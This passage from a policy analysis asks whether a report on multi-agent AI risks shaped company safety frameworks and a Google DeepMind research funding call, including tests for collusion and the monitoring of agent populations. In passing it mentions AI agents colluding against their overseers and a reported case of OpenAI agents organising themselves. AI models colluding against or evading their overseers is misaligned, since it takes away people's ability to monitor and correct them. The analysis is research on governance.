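A deliberate limit of scope is a more convincing explanation, at least for Google. If its policy staff followed Shah and colleagues in setting structural risks aside, they could have agreed with everything Hammond and colleagues wrote about conflict and still left conflict out. This explanation doesn't apply to agents that collude against their overseers.

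Weak evidence was also a reasonable excuse for some time, because people who write safety rules face criticism if they seem to prefer speculation to documented harm. CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation, criticised the Code's first draft for focusing on "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" at the expense of present risks to fundamental rights. A company that added collusion to its framework in 2025 could have expected similar objections.

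The excuse has two weaknesses. The companies have adopted tentative thresholds for other risks they can't measure well, and there is now more evidence. None of the three appears to have issued a new version of its framework since August 2026, when outside investigators described how OpenAI's agents had organised themselves. If the next versions still omit collusion, the companies can't easily blame a lack of real cases.

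The remaining possibility is that the companies were busy with other problems. Hammond and colleagues offered this explanation, noting that researchers are far from making even a single advanced system safe. Anthropic's many revisions of its other thresholds are consistent with it, since they must have taken up the time of people who might otherwise have considered groups of agents.

Competition for space affected other risks too. Both of the Code's 2024 drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the main systemic risks, but it isn't one of the four specified risks in the final text. It lost its place even though discrimination by software is well documented and many organisations campaign against it, so a risk's absence from a short list is a poor measure of how much influence its advocates had.

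For these reasons, the omission of conflict and miscoordination is nearly worthless as evidence about the report's influence. The omission of collusion is more informative, because Anthropic and Google had time to add it and at least part of it falls within their policies' scope. This is modest evidence that the report either didn't reach the people who write the frameworks or didn't convince them that collusion needs separate treatment.

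### Ten million dollars for research

Google also provides the clearest example of interest in these risks outside a safety framework. In April 2026 it updated its framework without adding anything about groups of agents. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million. Its partners in the call are the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Google DeepMind points out in the announcement that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation, a complaint Hammond and colleagues had already made.

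The money is for work in four areas: building realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces; studying how networks of agents become unstable; stress-testing the systems that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments; and developing ways to monitor large populations of agents after release. Much of this corresponds to what the Multi-Agent Risks report had recommended on evaluation and infrastructure.

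The call's main page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists the report as one of three papers that inspired the call. The other two are Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* and the thesis behind ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme, so each of the three came from one of the funders. The list shows that the foundation values its own report and that its partners were happy to include it, but not that the report persuaded any of them to spend money.

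Schmidt Sciences is the more informative partner because it produced none of the three papers. But it already had research programmes on trustworthy AI and on AI agents, so it may have needed little persuading.

The page credits the report for collusion, conflict and several risk factors. It omits miscoordination, which makes sense because the call focuses on agents that belong to different parties, and strict miscoordination is rare among such agents.

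Applicants have to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their chosen problem. Hammond and colleagues had also argued that private companies would do too little about multi-agent risks on their own. Google DeepMind is thus paying for research on the assumption that the market will leave some of these problems unsolved, while Google's framework does not commit the company to testing its own models for them.

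The call excludes projects that involve lobbying or attempts to influence legislation, as well as research that aims to advocate a specific policy. These exclusions may reflect the legal limits on lobbying by US charities rather than opposition to regulation. The funding can therefore affect rules only through the results of the research, for example if a regulator adopts a test for collusion that a grantee built.

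Such results may take a while. The Cooperative AI Foundation offers grants of up to $1 million for projects lasting one or two years. It expected to notify applicants in autumn 2026, so even a one-year project would finish in autumn 2027 at the earliest. If the EU reviews the Code in summer 2027, most grantees will not yet have anything to report.
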